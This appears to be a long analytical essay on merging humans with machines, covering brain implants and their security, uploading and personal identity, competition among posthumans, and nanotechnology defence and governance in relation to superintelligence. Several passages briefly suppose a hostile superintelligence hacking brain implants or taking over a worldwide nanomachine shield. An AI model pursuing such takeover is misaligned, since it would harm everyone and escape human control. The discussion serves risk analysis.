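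Defenders of merging with machines can also point out that people would do so gradually. After each addition, they could check whether they still acted as they wished, and remove it if they didn't. This works only if people can tell when something else is making their choices, which they can't always do.

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snowy scene to the right half of one such patient's brain and a chicken's foot to the left half. With his left hand, which the right half controls, he chose a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which handles speech, had not seen the snow. A person whose brain was linked to a computer might give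 similarly sincere but mistaken reasons for choices the computer had made.

The brain's anatomy also gives the optimists some support. When the bundle of nerve fibers connecting its two halves is intact, they behave as one person, so a good enough link between two thinking parts can produce a single set of aims. But the halves of a brain develop together and run at the same speed, and neither can become a thousand times larger than the other. Human control looks most secure when the machine part is small, but a small machine part also offers the least protection against a superintelligence.

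### Interfaces against AI on the calendar

Neuralink has fallen well behind its own plans. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a tally kept by fans, compares the number of implants with a forecast the company showed investors. Neuralink planned 11 implants for 2024 and did 3, then planned 27 for 2025 and did 16. It forecast 79 for 2026, but its total for all three years was only "30+" in late November.

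On the last day of 2025, Musk promised high-volume production of implants and almost entirely automated surgery in 2026. The head of a rival company took "high volume" to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising towards the low thousands, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients* (2026). Neuralink hopes to start implanting them in healthy people by 2030, while a product from Merge Labs may take years or decades, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. Altman himself has said he wouldn't have anything implanted in his head.

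Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence by 2031. If the number of people with Neuralink implants doubled every year from 30, it would reach about a thousand by then and pass a billion around 2051. His plan for a balance of power needs billions of human-AI pairs, so at that rate it would come about twenty years too late.

A device that needed no surgery could spread much faster than an implant. Smartphones reached a billion users about five years after the first iPhone. But a company would first have to test the device on people for years, even if AI sped up its design. Governments or companies would probably have to slow AI development for brain-computer interfaces to come first.

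### Hackers, employers and governments

Attackers can reach an implant through its wireless connection. In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues showed in a laboratory that they could reprogram a heart defibrillator by radio and make it deliver a shock. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues tested whether a cheap headset that records brain waves could reveal private information. They showed people numbers, banks and faces, and looked for the brain's response to something it recognises. This reduced the researchers' uncertainty about the information by roughly 15% to 40% compared with guessing.

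Someone who broke into an implant that reads brain activity could steal data or send commands in the user's name. If the implant could also write to the brain, they might cause pain or alter moods. Millions of people would probably use the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all at once. That weakens Musk's hope that merged people would keep one another in check. A hostile superintelligence, which would presumably be an excellent hacker, would also have a direct route into its opponents' brains.

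Employers could abuse implants without hacking them. Some mining companies already use headbands that read brain waves to detect tired drivers. This is a sensible precaution, but a manager could use the same readings to see who is bored or upset. The legal scholar Nita Farahani expects people to lose much of their mental privacy and freedom of thought while gaining new powers over their own minds, according to Lrytas' *Elono Musko kompanija gavo teisę atlikti pirmuosius smegenų implantų bandymus su žmonėmis* (2023). In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres asks who would own the computers running merged or uploaded minds, and expects the tech billionaires to keep everyone else out. A company might require its staff to have a basic implant and reserve the powerful ones for its owners.

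The gravest danger is a government that nobody could remove. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian states ended largely because new leaders lost faith in the system, often after comparing it with freer countries. He estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. In *Brain Computer Interfaces* (2021), Jack Rafferty argued that interfaces would raise this kind of risk. A regime that could read minds would find dissenters before they spoke to anyone, and one that could stimulate brains might punish disloyal thoughts or make loyalty feel good. It could also check the loyalty of each future leader. If such a regime lasted forever, it would be an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense.

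Present devices can't do any of this. Neuralink's electrodes sit in the motor cortex, and the software needs the user's help to learn their signals. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas used a brain scanner to recover the gist of stories people were hearing. Their decoder worked poorly on anyone whose data it hadn't been trained on, and people could defeat it by counting or silently telling themselves a different story. That protection may weaken if software can work on a new brain straight away, since it would depend less on the person's cooperation. Chip.pl reports that Neuralink wants to pool data from many users.

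Caplan's other estimates suggest that the number of governments matters more than brain access. He lowered his 5% estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25% if only one remained. Rivals can still defeat or outperform a regime that reads its citizens' minds. The Foundation for American Innovation essay describes a stranger way to lose those rivals, in which people use the technology to fuse with one another until only one or a few minds remain.

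### Cleverer people without machines

Some people who fear AI want to improve human intelligence by biological means instead. Yudkowsky has argued in interviews for this and for an international ban on building superintelligence. He hopes that much more intelligent people could work out how to make AI safe, or at least recognise when their solutions wouldn't work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, compared many methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) and had the most confidence in changing the genes of future children.

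The main attraction of genetic enhancement over merging with machines is that it adds no second agent. Any extra ability grows in the person's own brain, along with their emotions and attachments, so there is no question of whether the person or the machine is in control. Choosing among gene variants that many people already carry should also produce minds fairly like those we know, at least if the changes are moderate. Unlike brain implants, genes can't be hacked remotely.

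The simplest method is to create several embryos by IVF and implant the one with the best genetic prediction. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated the possible gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the genetic part of IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, and that geneticists could predict it perfectly. Choosing the best of two embryos would then add about 4 points on average, the best of ten about 11.5, and the best of a hundred about 19. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about 7 points because exceptional embryos are rare.

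Real predictions are much less accurate. In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the company Heliospect was offering selection among ten embryos with an expected gain of more than six IQ points. Larger gains would need something like growing eggs and sperm from the best embryos' cells and repeating the selection in the laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom thought five rounds of selection might add up to 65 points, but nobody has done this with human cells.

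Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI. Many of the people racing to build superintelligence are already extremely clever, and cleverer ones might get there sooner. Yudkowsky's answer is the ban, which would have to last a long time because a child conceived in 2027 would be unlikely to start research before about 2050. Editing genes in adult brains would be quicker if it worked, but many of the relevant genes probably act while the brain is growing, so changing them afterwards might do very little.

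## Whether a transformed humanity would have survived

Suppose that by 2200 everyone alive has merged with machines and no biological humans are left. The merged people remember their old lives, fall in love, make music and are moving out into the solar system. Whether humanity has survived depends on whether the question is about each person who merged, the human species, or the things people value.

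### Replacing a brain a few neurons at a time

In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge. Over five years, the clinic moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud. It would have to replace about 545 neurons every second to finish all 86 billion in that time.

On the psychological-continuity view, a person survives as long as someone later inherits their memories, beliefs and character. The customer survives if the new parts do the same work as the old ones. Kurzweil holds a version of this view, in which a person is a pattern, like the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. He argues that neurons replace all their molecules within a month without anyone dying. He exaggerates, because a neuron keeps the DNA in its nucleus for life. But most of its other molecules are replaced, so a person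 can't simply be a particular collection of matter.

On the bodily-continuity view, a person is a living brain and body. The person survives as the brain's molecules are replaced, provided the same organ keeps working, but would not survive having the brain replaced with electronics. The philosopher Christian Coseru proposes a biological view of the self, to which Susan Schneider responds in *Emergent Spacetime, the Megastructure Problem, and the Metaphysics of the Self*. Such views make it hard to say when a person whose neurons are gradually replaced would die. Losing the 545 neurons replaced in the first second would not kill anyone, and no later second seems any different.

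The British philosopher Derek Parfit used series of small changes like this in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that partway through, there may be no fact about whether the original person still exists. Once we know how much of the brain is left and how its owner thinks and feels, all we have left to decide is whether to call them the same person. A defender of the bodily view can accept this and still say that the customer is dead by the end, just as a man can go bald even though the loss of no single hair made him bald.

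Schneider also worries that chips might not support consciousness. If they don't, the customer's experience would fade while their behaviour stayed the same. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this is hard to believe. If every artificial part worked exactly like the neuron it replaced, the customer would still sincerely describe vivid colours after the colours had faded. They would be badly wrong about their own mind even though their reasoning was sound. Chalmers thought the experience would more likely remain. His argument is a good reason for hope, but interviewing the customer couldn't confirm it, because they would give the same answers either way.

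Even if the electronics don't threaten a person's survival, the enhancement might. Turner and Schneider point out that a radical change in memory or personality could break psychological continuity, and people would buy Merge because they wanted to change. Childhood suggests that people can survive large changes that happen gradually. Few adults remember being three, but nobody thinks the three-year-old died, and each year's self grew out of the last. If an upgrade multiplied someone's mind a thousandfold in a month, very little of the new mind might come from the old one.

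### Copying, with and without the original

Suppose a machine scans a person's whole brain at once, destroying it, and a computer starts running the copy. On the psychological view, the person wakes up in the computer, but on the bodily view, they are dead and someone else has their memories.

Turner and Schneider reject the idea that a mind can move between machines as software does. A program is a list of instructions, and like an equation it has no location and causes nothing by itself, whereas minds exist in time and make things happen. This shows that a person isn't a file on a disk, but it is a weaker objection to the view that a person is a running process, because a program running on a particular computer has a location and can make things happen.

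Schneider's argument about duplicates is harder to answer. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), she takes an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The android will take over his legal identity and property, and the original will live out his days in a colony on the moon. Jake lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when the doctor tells him he can come out, he realises he is still the one with the tumour.

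Schneider concludes that having Jake's pattern isn't enough to be Jake. If it were, both the man and the android would be him, but they can't be the same person, because one is about to leave for the moon and the other is not. She suggests that a person must also follow an unbroken path through space and time, as the man does and the android doesn't. If so, uploading would create a replacement for the person, who might die in the process without knowing it.

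The argument also counts against scans that destroy the brain. Killing Jake on the table would change nothing about the android. If the android isn't Jake while he is alive, it is hard to see how his death could make it Jake.

A defender of merging can reply that it need not create a duplicate. If artificial neurons replace the natural ones one by one inside a working brain, both the pattern and the path continue, and there is no second Jake. To show that this gradual merging kills people, Schneider would have to rely on the bodily view or her doubts about consciousness, and neither is established. However, the reply works only while the new parts stay in the skull.

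Merge moves its customers to distant computers, where anyone with access could copy them, so the problem of duplicates would return. According to *Artificial You*, a review of Schneider's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, even if the theory also requires an unbroken path, it still doesn't give a principled line between uploading and other changes.

Parfit's reply was more radical. He imagined surgeons moving each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. He couldn't be both of them, and neither had a better claim to be him, so strictly speaking he would no longer exist. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, he would have counted as that person, and a double success can't be as bad as death. He concluded that personal identity doesn't matter as long as someone carries on your memories, intentions and character.

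By this reasoning, Jake has most of what he wanted, even as he leaves for the moon. Few people in his place would find that comforting, and Parfit admitted that he found his own view hard to keep believing. Mergers can still be harmful on this view, because a merger is worse the less of the person it passes on.

Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" about these theories and, for now, prefer biological enhancements to ones that replace brain tissue. That is sensible for a healthy person with decades to live, but someone with Jake's tumour has much less to lose. If the bodily view is right, however, uploading everyone would kill more than eight billion people, whether or not the species survived.

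### Descendants or replacements

Most people take "human extinction" to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, but many of the philosophers who worry most about extinction don't. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* quotes Bostrom, who defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord, who values people as the only beings known to respond to moral reasons and counts any new moral agents they give rise to as part of humanity.

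Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond present human limits, can point out that species change anyway. Few people mourn the earlier humans who evolved into us, or would call it a tragedy if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into a more capable species. People who merged with machines would be our descendants in much the same way, but the change would happen sooner and by choice.

Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that, under Bostrom's definition, "humanity" would have survived even if a superintelligence killed everyone, because the superintelligence would itself be intelligent life from Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use a narrower definition, which covers only descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. That would presumably exclude a machine that felt nothing, but it might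 still include a conscious machine that had killed its makers.

Torres separates several kinds of extinction in Salon (2023). Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens when it dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens when there are successors but they lack some important attribute. A universal merger would therefore be terminal but not final, and it would also be normative if the merged people lacked such an attribute.

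In the July 2026 essay in *The Nation*, Torres describes uploaded people as minds without bodies that never age and can swap memories at a click, until they merge into a hive mind. Torres thinks they would be a new species of "digital posthumans". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes the same objection more sharply, saying that humanity would go extinct by following Altman's plan to avoid extinction. Torres accepts stone tools, pacemakers and cochlear implants because they improve human life without replacing it.

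This argument is strong for full uploads, though the hive mind is a guess about how they would choose to live. It is weaker for partial mergers, because a woman with a brain implant can still have biological children. If implants became slightly more extensive with each generation, no generation would clearly be the first of a new species.

Calling something extinction doesn't settle whether it is bad. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some philosophers think the state is a terrible loss in itself, because it rules out all future people and everything they might have achieved. Torres, with some qualifications, thinks only the process matters. On this view, if everyone freely decided not to have children and the species died out over 120 years, that need not be bad. By the same reasoning, a merger with machines that everyone freely chose and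 that hurt nobody would be an extinction but not a disaster. Torres's case against merging therefore has to rest mainly on the expectation that not everyone would choose it freely and that it would hurt people.

Finneron-Burns goes further and defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her view, a world of happy uploads would be no better than one in which humans had died out. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that something can matter to us even if it doesn't matter to the universe, and argues that we feel kinship with our own kind. But kinship may extend beyond biology. If the uploads were people's own parents and friends, with shared memories, many would feel closer to them than to biological strangers.

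Her view does avoid the philosopher Derek Shiller's conclusion that if artificial minds would live much better lives than people, humanity should arrange its own extinction to free up resources for them.

### What competition could take away

Even someone who doesn't care about species might care whether people who merge with machines are conscious, enjoy themselves and love one another. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that competition could eliminate all three even if nobody wanted it to.

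He described two ways it might happen. In the first, uploaded minds outsource their abilities. An upload rents a module for arithmetic, then one for planning, then one for dealing with people, because each does the job better and more cheaply than the upload can. Eventually the economy consists of specialised modules trading with one another, none of which is a whole mind that experiences anything. In the second, which he classed as a "whimper", the minds stay conscious but lose play, art and affection.

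The advantage doesn't have to be large. Suppose one upload in a million gives up play, and its lineage multiplies slightly faster than the rest in each generation. If s is the advantage per generation, then after n generations

odds = starting odds × (1 + s)ⁿ

where the odds are the number of minds that only work divided by the number that still play. They make up half the population when the odds reach one.

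| Advantage per generation | Generations to reach half | If a generation takes 25 years | If a generation takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | 3,600 years | 5 months |
| 1% | 1,388 | 35,000 years | 3.8 years |
| 0.1% | 13,822 | 346,000 years | 38 years |

A group with a 1% reproductive advantage per generation would grow from half the population to 99% in 462 generations. People have always faced selection of this kind, but they could ignore it because 462 human generations, at 25 years each, take about 11,500 years. In software that copied itself daily, the same change would take about 15 months, which is too fast to ignore.

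One objection is that play and affection are products of competition. Young animals learn by playing, and parents who love their children raise more of them, so evolution kept both traits. But an upload could copy a skill instead of learning it, and could copy an adult instead of raising a child, so play and affection might no longer be an advantage.

It is less clear that consciousness would disappear. Astral Codex Ten notes that consciousness may, with luck, be a basic feature of information processing, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete people would have it too. Otherwise, only a small subset of useful minds would be conscious. Nobody knows which is true, and Bostrom's outsourcing scenario depends on the answer.

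Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a world government, a superintelligent machine or a moral code strong enough to enforce itself. The singleton would change what competition rewards, for example by taxing minds that only work and subsidising those that also have a life outside work. In the example above, a tax that cut the growth of the work-only minds by 1% would be enough to keep the two groups in balance.

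A singleton could become the lasting world tyranny that Caplan feared, and it might also enforce a mistaken idea of what is valuable. Orders from Earth would take years to reach lineages that had spread to other stars, so the singleton would have to exist before they left, when people knew least about what they were regulating.

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that such drastic control may be unnecessary, because minds that value happiness could compete as hard as any others and enjoy themselves later. A lineage of such minds would give up play while it expanded and resume it once its resources were secure. This would fail if the competition never ended, or if the minds lost their original goals during the long wait, for example by remodelling themselves for work until they wanted nothing else.

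### People who say no

Many people would refuse to merge. One reason, Torres writes in Truthdig, is that software doesn't age, so a cruel ruler could torture an upload forever. A small number of refusals would be enough to keep *Homo sapiens* going. Torres cites estimates that a species like ours needs between 150 and 40,000 people to have enough genetic diversity to persist, so the population of one medium-sized town might be sufficient.

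Humans who don't merge with machines might not be left alone. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want posthumans to live alongside humans from people who want posthumans to replace them. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible, because unmerged humans would be useless to posthumans while using resources that posthumans could use for something else. Kurzweil has said that those who don't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

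Posthumans might give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. If posthumans collected the rest and their growth depended on how much energy they had, leaving the Earth alone would slow them by less than a billionth. By the formula above, even at one generation a day, a lineag​e that used the Earth's share too would need more than 80 million years to grow from one in a million to half the population. So competition alone wouldn't force posthumans to take the Earth. But at the start, the Earth would be nearly all they had, so the people who declined to transform would be in most danger then.

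People who merged with machines might also care about those who refused, at least for a while, because the two groups would be related. That is a better reason for hope than any offered for an alien AI, though people have often mistreated relatives and neighbours whose land they wanted.

Torres expects a few rich men to make the choice in any case. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) opens with Altman's remark that if he weren't involved, he would be asking why these people got to decide what happened to him. It also reproduces a post from October 2026 in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a program that starts the main program and then has nothing left to do. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts how the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an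 interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. His hesitation alarmed many people, but it was unclear whether merged descendants would count as the human race.

A vote wouldn't fully solve the problem. Parents who merged would be deciding for their children, and a majority that merged might stop running the farms and hospitals that everyone else needed. Scott Alexander compares being replaced to facing an alien fleet that plans to kill everyone and take the Earth. He argues that people would be right to fight the aliens, even if the aliens were cleverer and just as conscious, because humans have rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept successors that didn't take over by force.

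### One future, several verdicts

The world of 2200 described at the start of this section could have come about peacefully or violently, and it could later go wrong. The table shows whether humanity has survived, by each standard, in three versions of that world, none of which has biological humans.

| Standard | Everyone merges freely and lives well | The same, but competition later removes consciousness | A few merge and kill the rest |
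|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Everyone survives | Everyone survives the merger, but their minds disappear later | Only the few survive |
| Bodily continuity, if merging replaces the brain | Everyone dies | Everyone dies | Everyone dies |
| Survival of *Homo sapiens* | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity | Humanity ends | Humanity ends | Humanity ends |
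| Torres's view that only the process matters | Not bad, unless merging itself kills people | Bad only if the change causes suffering or early death | Terrible |
| Bostrom's standard of a future worth having | Success | Catastrophe | Possibly a success, after a mass killing |

Torres's verdict on the peaceful version depends on the puzzle about Jake. If replacing a brain kills its owner, then even a merger that everyone welcomed would kill billions of people. Nobody would complain, because the originals would be dead and their copies would all report that the merger had gone well.

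People who can't decide between these standards have a reason to go slowly, since they can still merge later but can't go back once they have given up their brains. However, anyone who dies of old age in the meantime loses the chance to find out.

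## Defence, order of arrival and the size of the risk

Anyone who puts off merging with machines still has to survive in the meantime, perhaps in a world where other people own nanofactories. Drexler and Kurzweil both hope that nanotechnology will protect against its own misuse. That works only if the defensive machines are ready in time, but Drexler expected the destructive ones to become possible first.

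### Active shields

Drexler used the term "active shield" for an automated defence made of tiny machines that would recognise and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy germs. He preferred this to a wall, because a wall is useless once something gets through it.

He didn't claim to know how to build a shield, but he thought nature showed it was possible. Cells have used molecular machines to fight viruses for a billion years. Defenders also have advantages that don't depend on the technology. They fight on home ground, with stockpiles and local knowledge, and they can act while the attacker is still multiplying.

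This is good evidence that defence can work, but weak evidence that it would work every time. Immune systems often fail, and a species survives these failures because an infection rarely kills all its members. A shield against machines that could consume the biosphere might have to succeed on its first real test.

Drexler proposed testing defences beforehand in sealed laboratories. He imagined a device the size of a thumb whose inner workspace, no wider than a human hair, would hold millions of assemblers. If anyone tried to open it, a small charge would burn the contents at nearly the temperature of the sun's surface. Engineers and hobbyists would use these laboratories to pit replicators and shields against each other, then test the best shields in Earthlike environments in space.

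He also expected AI to help a great deal. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than people, they could do a million years of engineering in one year. He thought this might be enough for the defenders to build a shield against every physically possible threat. So even in 1986, the best version of his defence relied on a very powerful AI that did what its owners wanted.

### One gap is enough

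A dangerous replicator is easier to design than a defence against it. Drexler compared the replicator to a bacterium and the defence to an immune system, which is far more complicated. Bostrom likewise expects a period in which people can build destructive replicators but cannot yet stop them.

The defender also has to succeed every time. If a shield stops each attack with probability q, and the attacks are independent, the chance that it stops all n of them is qⁿ. A shield that stops 99.9% of attacks has a 37% chance of stopping all of 1,000 attacks. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to fail at most about once in 100,000 attacks.

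That calculation treats every miss as fatal, which is too pessimistic if defenders can spot an attack early and send reinforcements. Suppose, for illustration, that they have spread 1,000 tonnes of defensive machines evenly over the Earth, and that each machine weighs as much as the micron-wide replicator described earlier. There would be about 560,000 machines on every square metre. If one replicator doubled hourly without leaving its square metre, its descendants would outnumber the machines there after about 19 hours, but would take about 68 hours to outweigh the whole stockpile. The defenders would therefore have about two days to bring in help after losing their local advantage.

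If the attacker released a million replicators in different places, the two days would shrink to 29 hours, and the defenders would have a million places to reach. Early warning and greater resources would then help much less. Defensive machines that could copy themselves would respond faster, but somebody would have to keep those replicators under control too.

Drexler expected the leading country to keep its rivals from catching up, so he thought attackers would have only what they could gather in secret. The shield would then be more like a police force than an army. He acknowledged that this would concentrate more power than ever before, and wanted democratic checks and public scrutiny to limit its abuse.

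Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, warns that skilled attackers could also turn the shield against itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He recommends several independent layers of security and constant improvement. A hostile superintelligence that took over a worldwide shield would have an army of nanomachines already in position.

### What the Foresight guidelines forbid

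Until shields exist, safety depends on preventing anyone from building dangerous replicators. The best-known attempt to write rules for this came from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit Drexler co-founded. He and other nanotechnology researchers began drafting the rules at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999.

The version reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* contains one central prohibition, which is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. In its 2004 version, the Foresight Institute went further and said that molecular manufacturing systems should contain no self-replicating machines at all. Developers should avoid using replicators for anything else except in approved and controlled circumstances. If they do build some, the main requirements are:

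- The machines must include two of Drexler's 1986 safeguards, dependence on something that only people supply and instructions that stop working if they mutate.
- Manufacturing devices must limit proliferation and leave records that investigators can trace.
- Developers must protect their designs from unplanned distribution.

The guidelines are voluntary, and under the 2004 version developers are supposed to grade themselves from 0 to 5 on each one. The industry scorecard has eight guidelines, so a company could score zero on the one against replicators able to live in nature and still get 35 out of 40. Foresight meant the scores to encourage discussion, but good marks elsewhere shouldn't make up for failing a rule against something that might destroy the biosphere.

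Voluntary rules have worked before. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. Privately funded laboratories submitted their plans for review even though they didn't have to, and the agency relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience. In June 2000 Zyvex became the first company to support the Foresight guidelines for nanotechnology, which Freeman Dyson thought might also be a little too cautious.

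The DNA precedent is encouraging about accidents, because most researchers want to avoid them, but much less so about deliberate harm. Jacobstein accepts that a determined and sophisticated opponent could get around most guidelines, and concludes that the world may need an active monitoring and immune system as well. He adds that such a system might need machines that replicate under outside control. A complete ban on replicators, the strictest form of the rule, could therefore rule out part of the defence.

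### Treaties, laws and force

The Foresight Institute concluded in 2004 that weapons based on molecular nanotechnology would not fall under existing arms-control treaties. Steven Umbrello and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, are more hopeful. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018), they suggest that the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could cover some of these weapons.

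How the law treats a weapon made with nanotechnology depends largely on the type of weapon. A poison gas is a chemical weapon whether it comes from a nanofactory or an ordinary factory, and an engineered microbe is a biological weapon. A diamond replicator doesn't fit either category well. Cheap missiles and drones from a nanofactory would be conventional weapons, which countries are generally allowed to own in any quantity.

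Governments have at least considered replicators. In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of whether replicators needed safety standards. The study was also to cover defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI and as "human brain extenders". But the study wouldn't restrict anyone, and the rules Foresight wrote specifically for replicators have no legal force. Ordinary laws on weapons, pollution and product safety would apply to much of what a nanofactory made, but they don't address the danger of a machine that copies itself.

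A ban on nanotechnology would be hard to define and even harder to enforce. Drexler argued that biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or economic benefits, so negotiators would find no natural point at which to halt research. Secret laboratories would be hard to find, just as nanotechnology arsenals would be hard to count. If only some countries banned the technology, the others would take the lead. Jacobstein points out that countries violated the treaty on biological weapons on a massive scale from the start. Nuclear controls have worked better, partly because bomb materials are scarce.

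Bostrom goes further than Drexler. He imagines that one laboratory has built a general assembler, that others are close behind, and that plans for a destructive replicator are already on the internet. He thinks responsible countries should then restrict assemblers until defences are ready and, as a last resort, use force against any country that refuses to cooperate, even if it has not attacked anyone.

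Drexler rejected suppression by force because it would mean conquering countries with nuclear weapons and then watching the whole world forever. Bostrom's proposal avoids permanent surveillance if the restrictions are temporary, but it doesn't avoid the problem of conquering nuclear-armed countries. It also requires the coalition to know who is building assemblers, which inspectors would struggle to find out.

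### Umbrello and Baum's balance sheet

The dangers of nanotechnology could be worth accepting if it reduced other dangers by more. Umbrello and Baum tried to find out by adding up its effects on six parts of society:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

V is the total value of atomically precise manufacturing. The other terms are its value for general wealth (G), the environment (ε), military affairs (M), non-military surveillance (Σ), AI (A), space travel (S) and anything else (X). They thought every term too uncertain to quantify, so they judged only whether each was likely to be good or bad and roughly how much it mattered.

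| Sector | Main benefits | Main harms | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Cheap goods and medicine | Unemployment, inequality, perhaps less sense of purpose | Modest benefit |
| Environment | Cheap solar power, carbon removal, cleaner factories | Easier mining and deforestation | Very large benefit, perhaps the largest of all |
| Military | Precision weapons that could replace nuclear ones | Small groups with powerful, easily hidden arsenals | Tentatively a net benefit |
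| Surveillance | Detecting terrorists and risky research; citizens watching the police | Oppression, at worst by a world government | Unclear |
| AI | Better monitoring of AI projects | Faster computers, so less time to make AI safe | Net harm, possibly large |
| Space | Lighter, cheaper and tougher spacecraft | None identified | Large benefit, but less urgent |

They tentatively conclude that the overall effect is positive, mainly because of climate change. Nanotechnology could make solar panels cheap enough to replace fossil fuels and to power machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In 2018 they wrote that solar power still couldn't compete with fossil fuels in most of the world. Ordinary factories have since made panels much cheaper, so nanotechnology now has less to add.

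Their most surprising judgement, given the fear of arms races, is that the nuclear powers might feel able to disarm if accurate weapons became cheap. They point out that armed forces increasingly prefer accurate weapons to very destructive ones, and that only about ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, of which only two ran an open-ended race. But GiveWell guesses that the most worrying products of nanofactories would include centrifuges for enriching uranium that were much easier to make. These could help smaller powers acquire nuclear weapons.

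Umbrello and Baum leave grey goo out of the total because few people want to destroy all life, and those few are unlikely to have the skill. GiveWell reports that Chris Phoenix, Drexler's co-author on safe manufacturing, thinks someone will probably try eventually, though he too considers other dangers more urgent.

The result depends heavily on AI. Umbrello and Baum say the total could become negative if the risk from AI, or from small violent groups, is relatively large. They gave AI less weight because they considered its danger more speculative than that of climate change and more dependent on software than on hardware.

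AI has advanced enormously since 2018, which affects their sum in two opposite ways. An AI catastrophe is now harder to dismiss as speculation, so anything that made one more likely would count for more. But if superintelligence arrives before nanotechnology, as now seems likely, nanotechnology can't speed up its arrival, and most of the harm in their AI row disappears.

Adding the sectors together also works badly for extinction. If nanotechnology helped to cause a disaster that killed everyone, nobody would be left to benefit from cheap solar panels. Umbrello and Baum make this point about space travel, but it applies to every benefit in the table. A small increase in the risk of extinction could outweigh large gains elsewhere, especially if we count future generations, as Umbrello and Baum do.

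### Which should come first

If people are going to develop both nanotechnology and superintelligence, they may be able to influence which comes first. Bostrom calls the general strategy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

He argued in 2002 that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. It could advise governments and speed up the design of defences, shortening the period of vulnerability. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without a superintelligence's help and then face the full danger from AI.

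Umbrello and Baum also report an argument from Bostrom's 2014 book and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that nanotechnology would make computers much faster. An early AI could then improve itself more quickly, and people would have less time to correct its behaviour.

Nanotechnology could greatly reduce the power that AI needs. GiveWell's list of targets from *Nanosystems* includes a computer that performs 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt. If a GPU performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the 200,000 GPUs that run Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story perform 2 × 10²⁰. Drexler's computers could do roughly the same on 20 kilowatts, about the power of eight electric kettles. The comparison is loose because an instruction and a GPU operation aren't the same thing. With such computers, a dangerous AI project might fit in a garage, and inspectors could no longer find it by looking for a huge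 data centre.

Umbrello and Baum object that Bostrom's argument assumes nanotechnology would do more harm than good without an AI to guide it, but the argument seems to need only that nanotechnology carries a serious risk that a superintelligence could reduce. Cars may have been worth having before seat belts, but it would still have been better to have seat belts from the start. The benefits of nanotechnology still matter, because people would go without them while waiting for a superintelligence.

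A bigger difficulty is that an unsafe superintelligence wouldn't remove the dangers of nanotechnology and might use it against everyone. The two technologies may also not arrive in a clear order. An AI could help a terrorist design a replicator years before any AI could run a reliable worldwide defence.

The case for developing nanotechnology before advanced AI is that it could help people handle AI better. Cheap, tiny sensors might let governments find secret AI projects and check their safety precautions. Bostrom himself allows an exception for people who think the first superintelligence should be an uploaded human, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. He also favours technologies that make people more intelligent, some of which nanotechnology might supply. Wiser people with more time to study AI might make fewer mistakes with it.

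But nanotechnology wouldn't delay superintelligence by itself. Faster computers would tend to bring it closer, so someone would have to use the new surveillance to hold back AI development. That would require a government strong enough to watch every laboratory and restrained enough not to abuse that power. Drexler's active shields require the same kind of government.

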